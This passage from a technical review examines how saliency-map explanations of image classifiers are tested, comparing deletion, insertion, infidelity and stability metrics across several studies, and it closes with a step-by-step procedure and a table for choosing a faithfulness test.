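Tomsett's group give two reasons. The first is that edge-like maps assign low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. The second is that LeRF starts with the most negative pixels in signed maps. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP did worse than random under LeRF on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

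The group also checked whether different tests give high scores to the same maps. For each saliency method, they correlated two tests' scores across the images. Faithfulness correlation and MoRF scores correlated only weakly, at 0.00 to 0.34 for the four methods. Scores from MoRF with the mean colour and MoRF with random colours correlated more strongly, at 0.58 to 0.77, but these are two versions of the same test.

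MoRF and LeRF probably disagreed about which images DeepSHAP did best on, even though the correlation between their scores reached 0.77. A high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. If the group correlated the raw scores, as they seem to have done, the images on which DeepSHAP did best in one order were mostly those on which it did worst in the other. A likely reason is that the model's confidence drops sharply on some images whatever the tester removes. Frogs may be an example, since their maps scored better than other classes' maps under MoRF and worse under LeRF.

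Fragile images also complicate a third check, which is whether the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image. Such images would produce this pattern even if the maps were random. For MoRF, the average correlations were 0.47 to 0.67, which Tomsett's group count as a sign of reliability. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses the check. Subtracting the score of a random ranking on the same image should remove most of the effect of fragile images.

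All these numbers come from one network and one set of very small images. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are, and recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own models.

### Resilience to noise and reaction to disruption

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, look for two kinds of failure. A test's scores may shift when nothing important has changed, or they may fail to get worse when the explanation has been ruined. Their tool, MetaQuantus, checks for both:

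1. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplying the network's weights by random numbers very close to 1.
2. Recompute the saliency maps and their test scores. The scores should have a similar distribution, and the ranking of the saliency methods should stay the same.
3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, using much stronger noise.
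4. Recompute the maps for the class the model originally predicted. The scores should now have a different distribution, and they should be worse.

Each of these four expectations gets a value between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average. The table shows the results for four input sensitivity tests on ImageNet, averaged over changes to the image and changes to the weights:

| Test | Overall score | Ranking positions kept after a minor change | Cases scored worse after disruption |
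|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

In the ImageNet experiment, a change too small to see was enough to make faithfulness correlation's new ranking of the saliency methods unrelated to its old one. Its value of 0.34 is about what chance would give, because the experiment compared three methods, and two unrelated rankings of three methods match in a third of their positions on average. This version of the test removes random groups of features, so drawing more groups might help.

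Max-sensitivity has the opposite pattern. It ranked the methods very consistently, but disruption worsened its score in only 23% of cases. In one of the two settings the figure was only 2.3%, meaning that the disrupted maps nearly always scored as more stable than the originals. This may be correct, because a ruined map can be very stable, but the overall score of 0.610 doesn't show how rarely disruption worsened the score.

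The overall scores are also lower than they need to be. The group compares the distributions by averaging p-values from a statistical test. These p-values average about 0.5 when nothing has systematically changed, so a test that handled every change perfectly would score about 0.875 overall, not 1.

Hedström and colleagues found that faithfulness tests, which include pixel flipping, ranked methods inconsistently, but they advise against dropping these tests. Simpler measures, such as how concentrated a map is, are easy to compute but give less information about how the map relates to the model. They also stress that a high score shows reliability, not validity. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

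### Eleven methods on three networks

In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues show how far the tests disagree on larger models. They compared 11 saliency methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images from the MedMNIST collection, and scored only the images that the model classified correctly.

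The table gives the ImageNet scores of five methods on ResNet-50, from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Kowsar's group included random-direction IG, which averages gradients along random paths, as a lower bound.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
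|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.773 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Random-direction IG | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.374 |

A different one of the 11 methods came first on each of the four tests, and three of those four methods came last on another test. Grad-CAM was best on insertion and worst on deletion, SmoothGrad was best on infidelity and least stable, and occlusion was the most stable and worst on infidelity. Random-direction IG came last on insertion, as intended, but did better on deletion than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

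The published scores are enough to calculate how well the tests agree. The next table gives the rank correlation between each pair of tests over the 11 methods on ImageNet, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse:

| Pair of tests | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Insertion and infidelity | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Insertion and max-sensitivity | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
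| Deletion and infidelity | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Deletion and max-sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Infidelity and max-sensitivity | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Two unrelated rankings of only 11 methods will have a correlation stronger than about ±0.6 roughly one time in 20. Only one of the 18 correlations is that strong, so there is little sign that any two of these tests measure the same thing. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that there are real trade-offs between faithfulness and stability. The last row supports this for ResNet-50, but on CLIP the methods with low infidelity also tended to be stable.

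The infidelity rankings are very noisy. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and these transformers use a smoother function, so the two methods should produce the same maps. Their insertion and deletion scores on CLIP are identical, but their infidelity scores are 0.139 and 0.143, a gap of about a fifth of the range across the 11 methods. Kowsar's group also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which removes the signs and units that infidelity depends on.

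Occlusion's perfect stability score of zero on ResNet-50 may also be an artefact, because a map built from the model's confidence should change at least slightly when the image does. The paper attributes the score to occlusion having no randomness, but occlusion has none on the transformers either, and it scored 0.467 and 0.494 there.

The ranking also depends on the data. On BreastMNIST's 156 ultrasound test images, Grad-CAM's results on ResNet-50 were the opposite of its ImageNet results. It had the worst insertion score (0.474, against 0.769 or more for the others) and the best deletion score (0.411, against 0.724 or more). Deletion scores as high as 0.9 mean the model stayed confident after most of the image was removed. This could happen in a two-class task if the model assigns a blank image to the more common class.

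Kowsar and colleagues average each method's rank across six metrics and use the result to recommend a method for each model and type of image. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. These recommendations need caution because two of the six metrics have identical values in every ImageNet row, so the average counts the same result twice. The main paper and the supplement also give different averages for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet (2.67 and 4.50). An average over tests that hardly agree is also hard to interpret, since it depends mostly on the choice of tests.

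### Does every method have to be faithful?

One response to this disagreement is to insist that every saliency method must be faithful, and to keep looking for one that passes every test. Boggust and colleagues see this view in the names researchers give their evaluations, such as "tests", "sanity checks" and "axioms". There is a good reason for it, since people read a saliency map as a statement about the model, and if the statement is false, a map that is quick to compute or easy to read is no better for it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, which they often don't examine, so a clear but false map may do more harm than a confusing one.

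Boggust's group disagree, arguing that a saliency map reduces a whole network to one number per feature, so every method has to leave something out, and what it can leave out depends on the user. To support this, they interviewed nine people for 30 to 60 minutes each: three machine learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All but the radiologist had used saliency methods before, and these eight sorted properties of the methods into essential, nice to have and unimportant.

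Five of the eight called input sensitivity essential, including a researcher who regularly alters the backgrounds of images and needs to know whether this affects the model. The biologist called it nice to have. Two of the developers called it unimportant. One said they use only data similar to the training data and don't worry about noise or other perturbations. The interviewers didn't discuss input sensitivity with the radiologist, who was new to saliency methods and cared more about getting the same map every time.

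The interviews show that people's priorities differ, but not that two of these users could safely do without input sensitivity. The developer's reason concerns noisy or altered images, whereas a removal test alters an image to check whether the map of the original is accurate. If a map highlights a dog's ears in an ordinary photograph and hiding the ears doesn't change the model's output, the map is misleading even for a user who never works with altered images. Nine people, four of them from the researchers' professional network, are also too few to show how common each need is.

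No method can pass every test, because the map that best predicts one kind of change to the input can be wrong about another. It therefore makes sense to test whether a map is faithful for the question the user is asking. A fast or simple method is then acceptable if it passes that test, and a good result on another test doesn't make up for failing it.

### How to choose and run a test

The following procedure uses the example of a hospital that wants to compare Grad-CAM with integrated gradients for a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

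1. State the question in terms of a change to the input. "Which method is better?" is too vague to test. "If we hid the highlighted region, would the model still predict pneumonia?" can be answered by running the model.
2. Pick the test that answers the question. Here it is deletion. If the hospital wanted to know whether the highlighted region alone was enough for the prediction, it would be insertion.
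3. Fix the settings before looking at any scores. These include the replacement, the patch size, how much of the image to remove, which class to record and how to scale the maps. Since black has a meaning in X-rays, the hospital might choose blur.
4. Add control maps. A random ranking and an edge filter suit removal tests. A constant map is most useful for tests of score size and stability, because it has no ranking for a removal test to follow. In a retraining test, the random maps should have regions as solid as those in the real maps.
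5. Compare the methods on each image separately. Subtract one method's score from the other's for every image, then report the average difference, an interval around it, and the share of images on which each method wins. Run any method that uses random numbers twice.
6. Repeat the test with a second, very different replacement, such as noise, and check that the order of the methods stays the same.
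7. Report all the settings along with the scores of the control maps, including any settings that gave a less favourable result.

Suppose the hospital tests 200 X-rays from 200 patients. Grad-CAM's AOPC is higher by 0.03 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√200, or about 0.011, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. Grad-CAM is probably the better method on average for this question, but it scores higher on only 116 images, or 58%, so the average is a weak guide to which method is better for any one patient. Including several X-rays from the same patient would make the interval too narrow, because they aren't independent.

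Researchers who have several questions should run several tests and report the results separately. The table lists the main options. A false pass is a good result for a map that should have failed.

| Question | Test | Cost | What a pass shows | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output fall when the salient features go? | Deletion, MoRF or comprehensiveness | One model run per step, for each image | The model responds more to these features than to the controls' features | The patches break the model whatever they cover |
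| Are the salient features enough for the prediction? | Insertion or sufficiency | One model run per step, for each image | These features support the prediction in an otherwise empty input | The map leaves out evidence that also mattered but was redundant |
| Do the scores add up to the right total? | Completeness | Two model runs per image | The total matches the output change from the baseline | The right total with the wrong features |
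| Do the scores predict the size of the change? | Infidelity or sensitivity-n | Often 100 to 1,000 model runs per image | The predictions hold for the kind of change tested | The method was built for that same kind of change |
| Do the removed pixels contain information about the class? | ROAR | A map for every training image, and 25 new models per method in the original design | The remaining pixels can't fully replace the removed ones | Solid blocks, even in the wrong place |
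| Can a new model learn from the kept pixels? | KAR | The same as ROAR | The altered images contain enough information about the class | Mask leakage |
| Does the map stay the same under harmless noise? | Max-sensitivity | One new map per noisy copy, often 50 per image | The map was stable for the copies tried | A constant map |
| Does the map ignore a shift that the model compensates for? | Input invariance | Two maps per image and a small edit to the network | The map doesn't depend on that shift | A constant map, or an edge filter if the shift is uniform |
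| Does the map change when the prediction does? | COSE | One new map per transformed image | The map changes more when the predicted class changes | Stronger transformations change both the pixels and the prediction |

A tester doesn't have to program all of these tests. Quantus, for example, an open-source library by Hedström and others, includes pixel flipping, faithfulness correlation, the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity. Dembinsky's review lists it with 27 metrics, and Hedström and colleagues used it for their MetaQuantus experiments. A library makes a test easier to repeat, but its default replacement and patch size are still settings, so they belong in the report along with the library's version number.
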